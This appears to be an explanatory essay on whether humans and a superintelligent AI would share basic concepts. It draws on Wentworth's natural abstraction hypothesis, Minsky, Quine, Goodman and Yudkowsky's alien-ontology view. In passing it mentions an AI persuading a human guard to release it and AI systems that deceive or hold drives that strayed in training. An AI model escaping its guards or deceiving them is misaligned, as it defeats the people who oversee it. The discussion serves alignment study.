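# Whether humans and superintelligent AI would share the same basic abstractions

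## What an abstraction is and what it means to share one

Any agent that predicts or acts in the world has to summarise it, because the world holds far more detail than the agent can store. These summaries are abstractions, and people share many of them, including cat, number and pain. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers intend, disagree about which human abstractions, if any, it would use.

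### A box of gas

A sealed box holding about 70 litres of air contains roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ molecules. If we treat each molecule as a point, a full description of the air at one moment takes six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity, or about 10²⁵ numbers in all. That is too many to write down, and for most purposes they aren't needed. Someone who knows the air's volume, amount and temperature can work out its pressure, the heat needed to warm it by one degree, and the speed of sound in it.

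An abstraction, then, is a summary of part of the world that keeps what matters for some range of questions and drops the rest. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, gave this idea a mathematical form. He starts from a small set of summary values, a, and a set of queries about the system. From the summary alone he reconstructs the system by the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond what the summary states. For a gas whose average energy is the only known fact, the principle gives each microscopic state x the probability

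p(x) = e^(−λE(x)) / Z

where E(x) is the energy of the state, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ is inversely proportional to the temperature. A single number thus fixes a probability for every possible arrangement of the molecules.

The next step is to put the same query Q to the real system and to the reconstruction, m(a), and to measure how far apart the answers are:

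loss = D[Q(p(x)) ‖ Q(m(a))]

Here p(x) is the real system's distribution and D measures the distance between two distributions. Millidge calls the average loss over all queries, weighted by their probability, the leakiness of the abstraction, after the programmers' saying that all abstractions leak. Temperature and the other variables in the abstraction leak almost nothing if the query is the pressure on the walls. If the query is where one particular molecule will be in a minute, the abstraction leaks badly, because the reconstruction gives only a broad spread of possibilities.

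How good an abstraction is depends on the questions it is used to answer. A physicist's frictionless plane leaves out friction altogether, so it is false of every real plane, not just imprecise. It still works well for questions that friction barely affects. This matters for the dispute about AI because two agents who ask different questions about the same world might do best with different abstractions of it.

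Temperature is also a latent variable, which is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly but that explains what it does observe. A person sees the column of liquid in a thermometer or the needle of a pressure gauge, and infers one quantity that accounts for both. (Temperature is a standard example of a natural latent, a latent variable that meets two further mathematical conditions.) An ontology is the whole set of concepts or variables in which an agent models the world. An engineer's ontology for the box contains temperature, pressure and volume, while that of a molecular simulation contains positions and velocities. One agent can have several ontologies. For example, a chemist may think in molecules at work and in hot cups of tea at home. An agent can also use an abstraction without holding it in full. Biologists reason about the oak genome and compare it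 with the beech genome, though none of them has memorized the sequence.

### Four things that sharing can mean

The statement that two agents share an abstraction is ambiguous. It can mean any of the following:

- the same variable does work inside both minds, so that each reasons with it;
- translation is possible, which means that someone could compute one agent's concept from the other agent's concepts;
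- both agents draw the same boundary on ordinary cases;
- both agents draw the same boundary on extreme cases too.

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that people run some procedure in their heads to decide whether a thing is a tree, and that a program that predicts human writing, such as a language model, benefits from a model of that procedure. A model of how people apply the label is different from a concept of what is actually a tree. The two give the same answer for the oaks and birches in a park, but different answers for a steel phone mast shaped like a pine. Drivers who pass the mast at speed call it a tree, so a model of the labelling procedure would also label it a tree. The same drivers would take the word back if they stopped to look, because they meant a living plant.

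Here the person and the language model agree on ordinary cases but disagree on an extreme one. They also use different variables, since one concerns plants and the other concerns what people say. Translation may still be possible. If the network also has variables for steel, antennas and growth, someone could in principle combine them into "actually a tree", although finding them in the network is a separate and difficult task. According to the same work, a system told to search for trees using the labelling concept would have the same problem as one trained on human ratings of whether things look like trees, because convincing fakes would score as well as real trees.

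The claim that training on text gives a network no reason to learn about trees themselves may be too strong. Text includes forestry manuals and corrections of earlier mistakes, which a network would predict better if it knew something about trees. A network could well learn both concepts. It would then be hard to tell which one a given instruction refers to.

Agreement on every case is a stricter test than people pass among themselves. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short statement of a research direction, observes that people seem to disagree about whether a colour is blue or green and how "freedom" applies to a situation, although they share "cat" and "pain". Two botanists can agree on how trees typically grow and branch but disagree about whether a large willow bush counts as one. Disagreement about borderline cases is therefore weak evidence that two minds have different concepts. The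 phone mast case is more serious because the two concepts track different things.

### Low-level and high-level

"Low-level" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In computer vision, a low-level feature is one that a network computes from the raw pixels in its first few layers, such as an edge, a curve or a patch of colour. In the debate about what concepts an AI would have, a low-level abstraction is one that physical structure mostly determines, such as object, number, edge or temperature.

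The concept of an edge is low-level in both meanings, since it is close to the senses and to physical structure. Number is far from the senses, yet anyone who counts correctly gets the same results. Colour categories are close to the senses, but the line between blue and green depends a good deal on human eyes, which have three kinds of colour receptor. A creature with different receptors could group the same surfaces differently. Closeness to physical structure is the meaning that matters for whether different minds would agree.

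High-level abstractions, such as betrayal and fairness, depend on many other concepts and often concern people and institutions. To recognize that someone has betrayed a friend, an observer needs the concepts of a person, of trust, and of what each of them knew and expected.

A 2020 online discussion about AI safety began with a forecast that AI systems would become easier to understand as they improved, because they would start to use human concepts, and that only much more intelligent systems would find better and stranger ones. A critic objected that this assumes concepts can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. The critic argued that there might be many groupings that are as useful for prediction as "tree" but that people can't form, and that people would never notice they were missing. The reply was that trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, which even aliens would pick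 out if they paid attention.

Another participant then argued that what counts as a tree depends largely on the world, whereas what counts as betrayal depends on how human minds work, which in turn depends on the concepts other people have. They thought an AI would quite likely think in people's low-level abstractions, such as trees, but would be much less likely to think in high-level ones, such as betrayal, unless its designers did something to make it do so. This difference seemed especially important to them because most of the key human values are very high-level.

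The reply accepted the distinction but drew the line in a different place. On this account, whether an agent forms a concept depends less on the concept's level than on whether the agent has to deal with the things it describes. An AI that has to deal with people, as early systems at least must, has strong reason to form a concept of betrayal. There is little reason for a mind to form the concept of a tree if it never has to deal with Earth.

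The reply is persuasive about prediction, because a system that negotiates with people will do badly if it cannot predict when they will feel betrayed. But this only ensures that the system and people agree on the cases the system commonly meets, and a variable it uses to predict people's reactions need not affect its own choices.

Image-recognition networks contain detectors for edges, curves and colours that people readily recognise, along with higher-level features that look strange. This is evidence that networks and people share features close to sensory input, but it is weaker evidence that a network would share the concept of a tree, which is low-level only in the sense that trees are physical objects.

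### The same predictions from different concepts

In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), the philosopher W. V. Quine considered a more general form of the problem by asking whether two theories could imply exactly the same observations and still differ about what is unobserved. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook produces a trivial example. The new book contradicts the old one, yet both predict the same reading on every instrument. Quine did not regard these as rival theories, because translating two words turns one into the other. His thesis was that a theory of the whole world is bound to have alternatives that fit the same observations but that people would see no way to reconcile by translating terms in this way.

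If Quine was right, two minds could agree on every prediction while neither used the other's variables and nobody could translate between them. In a milder case, their variables differ but translation is still possible. Suppose one agent classifies animals by twenty yes-or-no traits, such as feathers, a beak and laying eggs. It has a latent variable, "bird", and treats the traits as independent once it knows whether the animal is a bird. This model needs 41 numbers: one for how common birds are, twenty for how often each trait occurs among birds, and twenty for how often each occurs among other animals. A second agent has no such variable and instead keeps a table with the probability of every combination of traits, which takes 1,048,575 independent numbers. The table can reproduce every prediction of the first model exactly, and an outsider could use statistics to recover the concept of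 a bird from it.

The two agents make the same predictions but need very different amounts of resources. Quine's thesis concerns which theories are logically possible. It leaves open which of them an agent with limited memory, data and time would arrive at. The natural abstraction hypothesis addresses that question. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who has done most to develop it, states it as the claim that most human concepts summarise information that is relevant far away, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same concepts.

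Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", from his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, raises a similar difficulty about new cases. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date.

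Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition is no reason to dismiss it, because which concept looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Let "bleen" be the counterpart of grue, with blue and green exchanged. For a speaker who begins with grue and bleen, the definition of green needs a date: an object is green if someone examines it before the date and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. A common reply is that physical detectors favour green, since an eye or a camera can detect it without a clock but cannot do the same for grue. If so, minds with bodies and instruments of roughly this kind would avoid grue itself. Less contrived concepts could still agree on every case seen so far and differ on a later one, as the labelling concept of a tree does at the phone mast.

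The question becomes practical when people build a system more capable than themselves. *Convergence of abstractions* gives two reasons for studying it. First, human values are expressed in human abstractions, so a system meant to act on those values probably needs sufficiently precise versions of the same abstractions. Second, people who want to understand the inner workings of a trained system have to translate what they find into their own terms. Translation alone can be enough for inspection. Engineers who want to know whether a plan would deceive them need a way to compute "deceive" from the system's variables, whether or not the system reasons with that concept. Instructing a system requires agreement on extreme cases as well. A person who tells a system to avoid harm wants "harm" to keep its meaning in situations that no human has considered, and a more capable system is likely to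 reach such situations and act in them before its makers can check how it interpreted the word.

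## The case that the world fixes which abstractions are useful

Some researchers think that certain summaries of the world are so much easier to compute or more useful than the alternatives that any capable mind will come to use them, whatever it is made of. If they are right, a superintelligence would share at least some human concepts without being taught them.

### Minsky's argument about aliens

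Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made an early version of this argument about aliens. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he concluded that people could converse with aliens who were willing, because both would think in similar ways. He derived two principles from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. The principle of economics is that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage these resources. The principle of sparseness is that every evolving intelligence will eventually come across certain ideas, including arithmetic, because they are far simpler than any others that could serve the same purpose.

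His evidence for sparseness came from Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a short table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow listed these machines in order, starting with the smallest sets of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, again and again, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky expected that a machine with a similar but not identical way of counting would appear only much later in the list, and would be too complicated for any brain to be likely to find it first.

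The reason is that there are few short sets of rules. Only about two million strings of binary digits are 20 digits long or shorter, so rule sets of that size can produce at most about two million different outputs. There are roughly 10³⁰¹ possible outputs that are 1,000 digits long, and almost none of them can be produced by a short set of rules. If one digit is changed in an output that a short set does produce, the new version will usually need a longer set.

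Arithmetic is rigid in the same way. If we declare that 139 equals 145, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but a shepherd could not use it to keep track of a flock.

Minsky's case for objects, causes and goals rests mostly on efficiency. A scene with 50 features has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets of features. A creature that treated every combination as new would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divides the scene into objects, it can use the same brain machinery on each in turn, so it has less brain to carry and feed. Causes are useful because they pick out the features that help predict the results of actions. For goals, Minsky pointed to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, a theory from the late 1950s in which a system makes progress by replacing each difficulty with lesser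 ones. He knew of no other idea as powerful, but he saw no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must use it.

The case is stronger for arithmetic than for the rest, though even there the experiment covered only very small machines of a single design. Minsky also used sparseness to answer the old worry that two people might mean different things by "green" and never notice. He argued that one of the two meanings would probably be far more complicated, so both people would build the simpler one. This assumes that both people find the same things simple, which Goodman's argument about grue puts in doubt. The assumption probably holds for two human brains, but it is less clear that it would hold for a brain and a very different machine.

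Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He accepted that they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still have to survive and extend their control over the physical world. With beings past that stage, he hoped only that people would still share the concepts used to keep track of space and time. A superintelligence that still needed energy and materials would face many of the constraints he described, but they would limit it less because it would have far more memory and computing power.

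### Wentworth's three claims

Minsky argued mainly from the cost of thinking. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis begins with the things that minds think about. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divided it into three claims:

- abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant far away;
- human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language;
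- convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Any of these claims could be false while the others were true. The world might have short summaries that people use but a very different mind does not, or machines might agree with one another on summaries that no human has used. Wentworth therefore proposed a separate kind of experiment for each claim. To test human-compatibility, for example, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate which information about each part reaches distant parts, and check whether the result resembles a concept people have.

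### Why distance destroys detail

Wentworth often uses the example of a gear. A ten-gram steel clock gear contains about 10²³ atoms, but to predict the position of the clock's hands, we need only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned.

The rest of the detail fails to reach the hands for two reasons. First, forces act locally, so an atom in the gear can affect the hands only by pushing on its neighbours, which push on theirs, and so on through every part in between. Second, each step adds noise. At room temperature the atoms vibrate at a few hundred metres per second in constantly changing directions, so a slightly stronger push from one atom is soon lost in the jostling of the others.

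A gear's rotation survives averaging over its atoms because all the atoms share it. If the gear turns at five radians per second, a patch of metal one centimetre from the axis moves at five centimetres per second. The atoms in the patch move thousands of times faster than that as they vibrate, but a cubic millimetre of steel contains nearly 10²⁰ of them, and their vibrations cancel almost completely in the average. Dividing the patch's speed by its distance from the axis gives the speed of rotation, and a patch two centimetres out, moving at ten centimetres per second, gives the same answer. When the gear drives another with twice as many teeth, the second gear turns half as far, however the individual atoms in the first vibrate.

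Detail would disappear even in a world with no random noise. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth explains why using billiard balls that collide without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles an observer's error about a ball's direction. If errors in position grow at the same rate, an error of one nanometre becomes an error of one metre after about 30 collisions, and an observer who measures a thousand times more precisely can predict only ten collisions further. The number of balls and their total energy stay the same throughout, so they remain useful for prediction long after everything else about the starting positions has become useless.

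Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this to information that passes through a long series of layers, where only what the layers transmit almost perfectly can matter at the far end. The surviving information can still be large, since a fibre-optic cable transmits billions of bits per second with hardly any errors. The idea that a little information is enough to summarise a system's distant effects is therefore a claim about what most systems in this universe happen to be like. In a numerical example, Wentworth measured how two distant parts of a system vary together and separated the relationship into components ordered by strength. The strongest was about 5,000 times as strong as the second, which was about 600 times as strong as the third. One or two numbers therefore accounted for nearly all of the relationship, though the example does not show whether people would have a name for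 them.

"Far away" depends on the size of the system. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, suggests it might mean a few centimetres from a fly but thousands of kilometres from the sun. The information that survives at a distance can also depend on direction. Filan asked about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answered that the television signal would be a natural abstraction within the cone of air it crosses. If so, two observers in different places could need different summaries of the same house.

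### From the world to the mind

The argument for convergence is that most minds deal with most of the world from a distance. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, uses the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track the movement of each hair on the cat, because those movements have no effect on the mouse that it could predict. It does need to know the cat's position and direction. An animal that wanted to follow the cat or steal its food would need the same information. Wentworth told Filan that this holds for action as well as prediction, since an agent can change something far away only through the quantities that carry over the distance.

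Limited memory strengthens the argument. Most ways of discarding information lose something important while keeping useless detail, so only a few summaries are worth storing. Minds with different aims would still benefit from keeping many of the same ones.

This gives only a loose kind of agreement, and *Natural Abstractions* sets out what else the hypothesis needs. One mind might track a gear's rotation speed, another its temperature, and a third a weighted mixture of the two. Varying the weights would produce endlessly many abstractions, each slightly different from the next. The hypothesis therefore includes the claim that the abstractions minds actually use are roughly discrete, so that they include speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures. A further claim is that any general-purpose mind can learn the abstractions it lacks. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it,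 but they acquire one after a few encounters. If the same is true between people and machines, people could learn an advanced system's unfamiliar concepts, except those too large for a human brain. That exception could matter a great deal for a superintelligence, which might have room for far more detail than any person.

### Children's words and old theories

Wentworth's main evidence that people already share a small stock of candidate concepts is how quickly children learn words. There are 512 possible pictures made of nine squares that are each black or white. A rule for deciding which of them show an apple must label each one yes or no, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no preference among them would need to see all 512. For pictures that contain a million bits, the learner would need 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ labelled examples.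 Babies need only one or two, so they must already favour a tiny fraction of the possible rules, and the adults who teach them must favour much the same ones.

This shows that human learners share strong preferences, but those preferences could have two sources. The world may make apples stand out to any learner, as Wentworth thinks, or evolution may have given all human brains the same biases. The example of the baby fits both explanations, because every baby has a human brain. *Natural Abstractions* therefore treats similarities between people as weak evidence about minds in general. Comparisons between brains and separately trained neural networks are a better test.

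Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless a few variables could often summarize everything that matters to a result. Countless things could affect how fast a sled goes down a hill, including the phase of the moon. But an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them, such as the slope and the sled's weight, gets the same speed each time.

Scientific concepts also tend to keep working outside the conditions in which people formed them. AISafety.info notes that Newton's law relating force, mass and acceleration still works on the moon, and suggests that aliens of about human size on a similar planet would arrive at Newtonian physics, or at general relativity if they were more sophisticated. Relativity changed the meaning of mass and momentum, but at the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second, its formula for momentum differs from Newton's by about five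 parts in a billion. Engineers who know relativity still use Newton's concepts for bridges and cars. Temperature also remained useful after physicists explained it as the motion of molecules.

Other concepts did not survive, such as caloric, the fluid chemists once used to explain heat. Looking only at the concepts that lasted makes the record seem better than it is. The record also comes from human scientists, who share the same senses and work on roughly the same scale.

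Filan raised a related difficulty about whales, which people used to classify as fish. Wentworth replied that words refer to clusters of similar things and that a whale lies near the edge of two clusters. It resembles fish in body shape and mammals in genes and metabolism. Biologists mostly study genes and metabolism, so they find it more useful to call it a mammal. He thought that if a concept were truly unnatural, people who used the word for it would keep confusing one another. On this view both concepts are natural, but facts about whales do not settle which one a mind will use, because that depends partly on what the mind wants to know.

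### Useful, findable or indispensable

People who call an abstraction natural may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weakest is that many agents would benefit from having it. A symbol for zero would have been useful to any Roman merchant, yet Roman numerals have none, so usefulness alone does not ensure that anyone finds an idea. The strongest is that some tasks are impossible without the abstraction. Minsky came close to this claim when he called the concept of a thing "indispensable" for managing space and materials. But the agent described earlier, which keeps a table of every combination of animal traits, can predict as well as one that has the concept of a bird, though it needs a vast amount of memory. For many concepts, then, whether an agent can do without them depends on how limited the agent is.

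Wentworth's own position lies in between. According to *Natural Abstractions*, he expects convergence among "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Brains and neural networks are distributed in that many small parts do the work together. Local selection changes a system in small steps and keeps what improves the results, as evolution does with animals and training does with networks. Separately formed minds could well share an abstraction that such a process can reach step by step.

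Good performance alone does not determine what happens inside a system, so the argument also has to consider the search that produced it. Wentworth gave Filan the example of a system that encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs, which could act perfectly while its internal activity looked like noise. He expects training to avoid such designs because it favours solutions that still work when the data change a little, and solutions that many nearby settings of the network also produce. This is a plausible reason to expect familiar concepts in a trained network, but a weaker reason to expect them in a superintelligence that could redesign itself deliberately, since it could adopt designs that no series of small improvements would reach.

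### Shah's version and Wentworth's confidence

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, took a more limited view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). His forecast resembled the one that opened the 2020 discussion, and he gave a reason why more capable systems would come to use human-like features. A system trained on a narrow task can rely on features that work only there. For example, a program that sorts photographs of cows and camels may do well by checking for grass or sand, but it will fail on a cow at the beach. Training on a wider range of situations pushes it towards features of the animals themselves. Shah thought this would lead systems to concepts such as object, cause, three-dimensional space, agency and deception.

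An interviewer asked Shah why the systems would not go past human features to better ones, and he said he thought they eventually would. But he expected them to pass through something like the human set first, and he would have been surprised if concepts such as deception quickly stopped playing any part in their reasoning. He thought three-dimensional space would probably stay useful however capable a system became. He described most of this as intuition. He was focused on systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as people, which could then help with later problems. If he is right, people have a better chance of understanding the first systems beyond human level, but later ones may think in concepts that people don't have.

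Wentworth is more confident, though not certain. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he looked for the one belief behind most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be fatal to humanity by default. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have ontologies alien to people's, at least where it matters. Wentworth gave "maybe about 10-20%" to Yudkowsky being basically right about this, and thought most technical hopes for alignment would fail in that case. The figure is a personal judgement, not derived from a theorem or experiment, and it concerns translation. In the world Wentworth thinks more likely, most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into a strong AI's ontology, even if the AI does its own reasoning with different variables.

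## The case that a superintelligence would think in alien concepts

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the opposite view most bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. In item 33 he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

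GPT-3 consists of about 175 billion numbers, and nobody could tell from them what it was thinking. Yudkowsky added that even if people could see the thoughts behind the numbers, they would probably find nothing that translates well into human thought. Better tools for reading networks would reveal those thoughts but would not make them any more familiar.

In the preamble on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky calls the list a set of rants and says he is "not particularly happy" with it, so the wording of item 33 is a poor guide to his exact position. In item 21 of the same list, he argues that reality corrects false beliefs. If a system expects a dropped glass to float, its prediction fails and training changes it. Capable systems should therefore agree about many facts, though they need not use the same variables, since the agent with a table of animal traits gets the same corrections as the agent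 with a concept of "bird".

In item 32, Yudkowsky argues that words capture only the surface of human thought, so a system that learns from text has access to what people wrote but not to the mental processes behind it. If he is right, a network could learn how people use a word without acquiring the concept they have in mind. For example, it could learn to apply "tree" to the phone mast that drivers mistake for one.

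Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* describes a small region of human minds inside larger regions of transhuman and posthuman minds. A vast space of other possible minds surrounds these regions, and some of those minds are too odd to count even as posthuman. The essay describes which minds are possible but doesn't estimate how likely people are to build any of them. Minsky's experiment with Turing machines shows why that likelihood matters, because a search that starts with the smallest machines soon finds counting even though almost all possible outputs are complicated.

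### From electrons to effort

Yudkowsky gave a more careful version in a 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expected some overlap on concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap on concepts to do with action, and the least on concepts he calls reflective, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind using them.

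Concepts about what an agent can do with an object depend more on the agent than concepts in physics do. An electron has the same charge whoever measures it, and a chip designer who got the charge wrong would make bad predictions. But a chair is something to sit on only for an animal with hips and knees. A program in a data centre has no use for grouping objects by whether it can sit on them, though it might group computers by whether they accept its commands.

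Yudkowsky gives "easy to understand" as an example of a mind-dependent concept. Most people find it easy to recognise a friend in a crowd and very hard to multiply two 30-digit numbers in their heads, because the human brain is good at faces but can hold only a few digits at once. A simple calculating program could easily do the multiplication but could not recognise the friend.

An AI might therefore classify different problems as easy or hard than people do. Yudkowsky thinks it may not make the distinction at all, because easiness is not a feature of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. People can feel how much effort a task takes, and they use that feeling to compare tasks that have little else in common. An AI might instead rate a problem by how well each of seven kinds of method works on it. Multiplication could score high for step-by-step calculation and low for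 pattern recognition, while recognizing a face could score the opposite way. The AI would not have to combine the seven scores into one. Yudkowsky still allowed that "easy to understand" may be general enough for a translation to exist.

His doubt about effort fits some systems better than others. GPT-3 does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, however hard the question. Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and can use many more steps on a hard problem. A system with a limited number of steps would benefit from estimating how many a problem will take. That estimate would be something like effort, though the system might not find the same problems hard as people do.

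A system that deals with people also has to know what they find easy to understand. One participant in the 2024 discussion asked whether an AI without the concept "easy to understand" would be bad at persuading a human guard to release it, since it might choose arguments too complicated to follow. Wentworth agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI would not apply this concept to its own thinking the way people do. But he thinks, without much confidence, that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that models people. If so, the AI would learn it by observation, as it learns about electrons. The concept would then be enough for translation, even if the AI didn't use it to judge its own work.

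It isn't always clear which concepts are mind-dependent. A participant in the same discussion classed "appealing" as mind-dependent, but not "apple", "gluon" or "marriage". Someone objected that if a couple had a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say they had never been married, while others would say they had. The answer depends on how much weight the speaker gives to religion and law. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* extends this worry to questions that sound entirely factual, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal. If this is right, Yudkowsky's gradation also applies to extreme cases of ordinary concepts. The gradation matters to him largely because he regards human values as heavily mind-dependent.

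Another participant asked whether two people would have the same problem, since human brains also differ from one another. One answer was that people share most of their brain design, and that a person and an AI would differ much more. This makes the problem one of degree, and nobody in the discussion said how much difference would be too much.

Wentworth says that pessimists actually expect a faithful translation of human concepts into the AI's ontology to be very long, although his simplified version of their argument assumes that no translation is possible. If the translation took 1,000 bits to specify and people's tests could settle only 100 of them, 2⁹⁰⁰ candidates would pass every test, and only one would be the intended translation. Yudkowsky also doubts that current methods can aim a system at a chosen concept even when a short translation exists, and he guesses that this doubt accounts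 for more of the disagreement.

### What the 2025 book adds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book mainly argues that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built.

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that training on human text makes human-like concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking. A language model learns facts about "love" and "kindness" because they help it predict the next word. But they say this "doesn't help much". Monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but they will still fail. Similarly, they argue, an AI that has words for what people care about is more likely to pursue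 those things exactly as people mean them, but is still very unlikely to do so.

This argument is mainly about goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to such worries, which he describes as concerning strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training. An AI could have alien drives without alien concepts, just as a burglar and a homeowner have different goals but the same concept of a lock.

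In the supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* addresses concepts more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a certain bar will say. Learning this would not make her drunk, and if she did get drunk, her predictions would get worse. They also point out that people can predict one another's anger by letting part of themselves be angry, because all human brains have the same basic structure. A language model starts without that template and has to learn about anger from the outside.

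The example gives some reason to doubt that a model which predicts human feelings also has them. But the actress has the concept of drunkenness, since she can say which customers are drunk. The supplement therefore gives a reason to doubt that an AI would *use* human concepts about the mind the way people do, and a weaker reason to doubt that it would have them in a form people could find.

### Many directions instead of one scale

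The critic in the 2020 discussion objected to ranking concepts on a single scale, for a reason that applies whether or not a concept is about the mind. Describing an abstraction takes many bits of information, so abstractions probably vary in many ways at once. An AI rising past human ability would need concepts about as useful as people's, but they could be quite different.

A ring road illustrates this. Drivers leaving the city centre all have to cross it, but they can cross at different points. If two drivers each pick a direction at random, the chance that they cross within 60 degrees of each other is one in three. For random points on an ordinary sphere the chance is one in four, and for a sphere in 100 dimensions it is about one in 20 million. A full set of concepts would take far more than 100 numbers to describe, so two sets picked at random would be even less likely to be close.

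The weak point in the critic's argument is the assumption that directions are random. Real drivers mostly leave a city by its main roads, so many of them cross the ring at the same few places. Minsky and Wentworth in effect argue that the world has main roads, because some concepts are much simpler or more useful than anything near them. The critic's argument shows that reaching human ability does not by itself guarantee human concepts, but it cannot establish whether some concepts stand out in this way.

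Later writers have also rejected a single scale for intelligence as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some abilities and fall far below them in others. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects AI to surpass people in more and more respects and calls its intelligence "not directly comparable to human intelligence". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the passage in a commentary and agreed that an AI need not be better at everything to be dangerous. However, uneven abilities are only indirect evidence of alien concepts, since a pocket calculator far exceeds people at arithmetic but works with ordinary numbers.

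The critic argued that people miss useful groupings they cannot form, and pointed to late discoveries as support. Entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, would have been useful for prediction long before anyone thought of it. So would inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. People are more likely to lack concepts for things that, unlike trees, their ancestors never had to predict. Both examples also support the other side, since people eventually found these ideas and can now teach them. But the lack of examples of concepts people cannot form is not evidence that there are none, because no one could give such an example even if there were some.

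### Prediction without concepts

A mind might even do without discrete concepts. The critic imagined one that knows that 90 per cent of blue objects are egg-shaped and 95 per cent of cubes are red, but never sorts the objects into two kinds. In the example of animals with twenty traits, a mind that stored the frequency of each trait and each pair of traits would need 210 numbers, compared with 41 for the agent with the concept of a bird and more than a million for the full table. Storing the pairs is manageable for 20 traits, and they could often support good predictions. For 1,000 traits, the pairwise method would need 500,500 numbers, while the model with a single latent variable would need 2,001.

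An outsider could still recover something like "bird" from the pairs, as from the full table, so this mind would not be entirely alien. Recovering a human concept from a more detailed model is much harder. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a room containing a person and a computer that simulates individual molecules to predict what a camera will record. Understanding a question about the objects in front of the camera does not enable the person to read the answer from the simulation.

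The critic's most extreme example was AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations. AIXI never needs the concept of a tree, but no computer could run it. The critic suggested that some fast methods might also do without discrete concepts, but gave no example of one that could predict the everyday world.

### The reply from limited resources

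The critic's opponent answered that if people have not found a better concept, they probably lacked the data, computing power or logical ability to find it, and that an AI of similar ability would lack them too. The critic had suggested that adding noise to the boundary of a better concept could produce a nonhuman one of roughly human quality. For instance, a noisy version of "bird" might leave out ostriches and include the platypus. The opponent replied that finding the noisy concept would take as many resources as finding the better one.

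The reply works well against this example. A mind with the noisy concept would have to remember the exceptions, and would wrongly expect a platypus to have feathers. The reply is weaker as a general argument, because machines and people have different limits. Language models train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 17,000 years to get through one trillion. A machine could easily find a pattern that shows up only across millions of documents and that no person could detect, yet the same machine may have far less experience than a toddler of picking things up and dropping them.

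A superintelligence would also have looser resource limits overall. *Davey Morse's Shortform* suggests that a much larger brain would support more concepts and finer ones. Finer concepts need not be hard to translate, since a painter who distinguishes forty blues can still call them all "blue" to other people. Translation becomes difficult when new concepts cut across the old ones rather than subdivide them, and extra memory would allow a system to store both kinds. The reply based on limited resources is therefore most convincing for systems close to human ability and gives little assurance about later ones.

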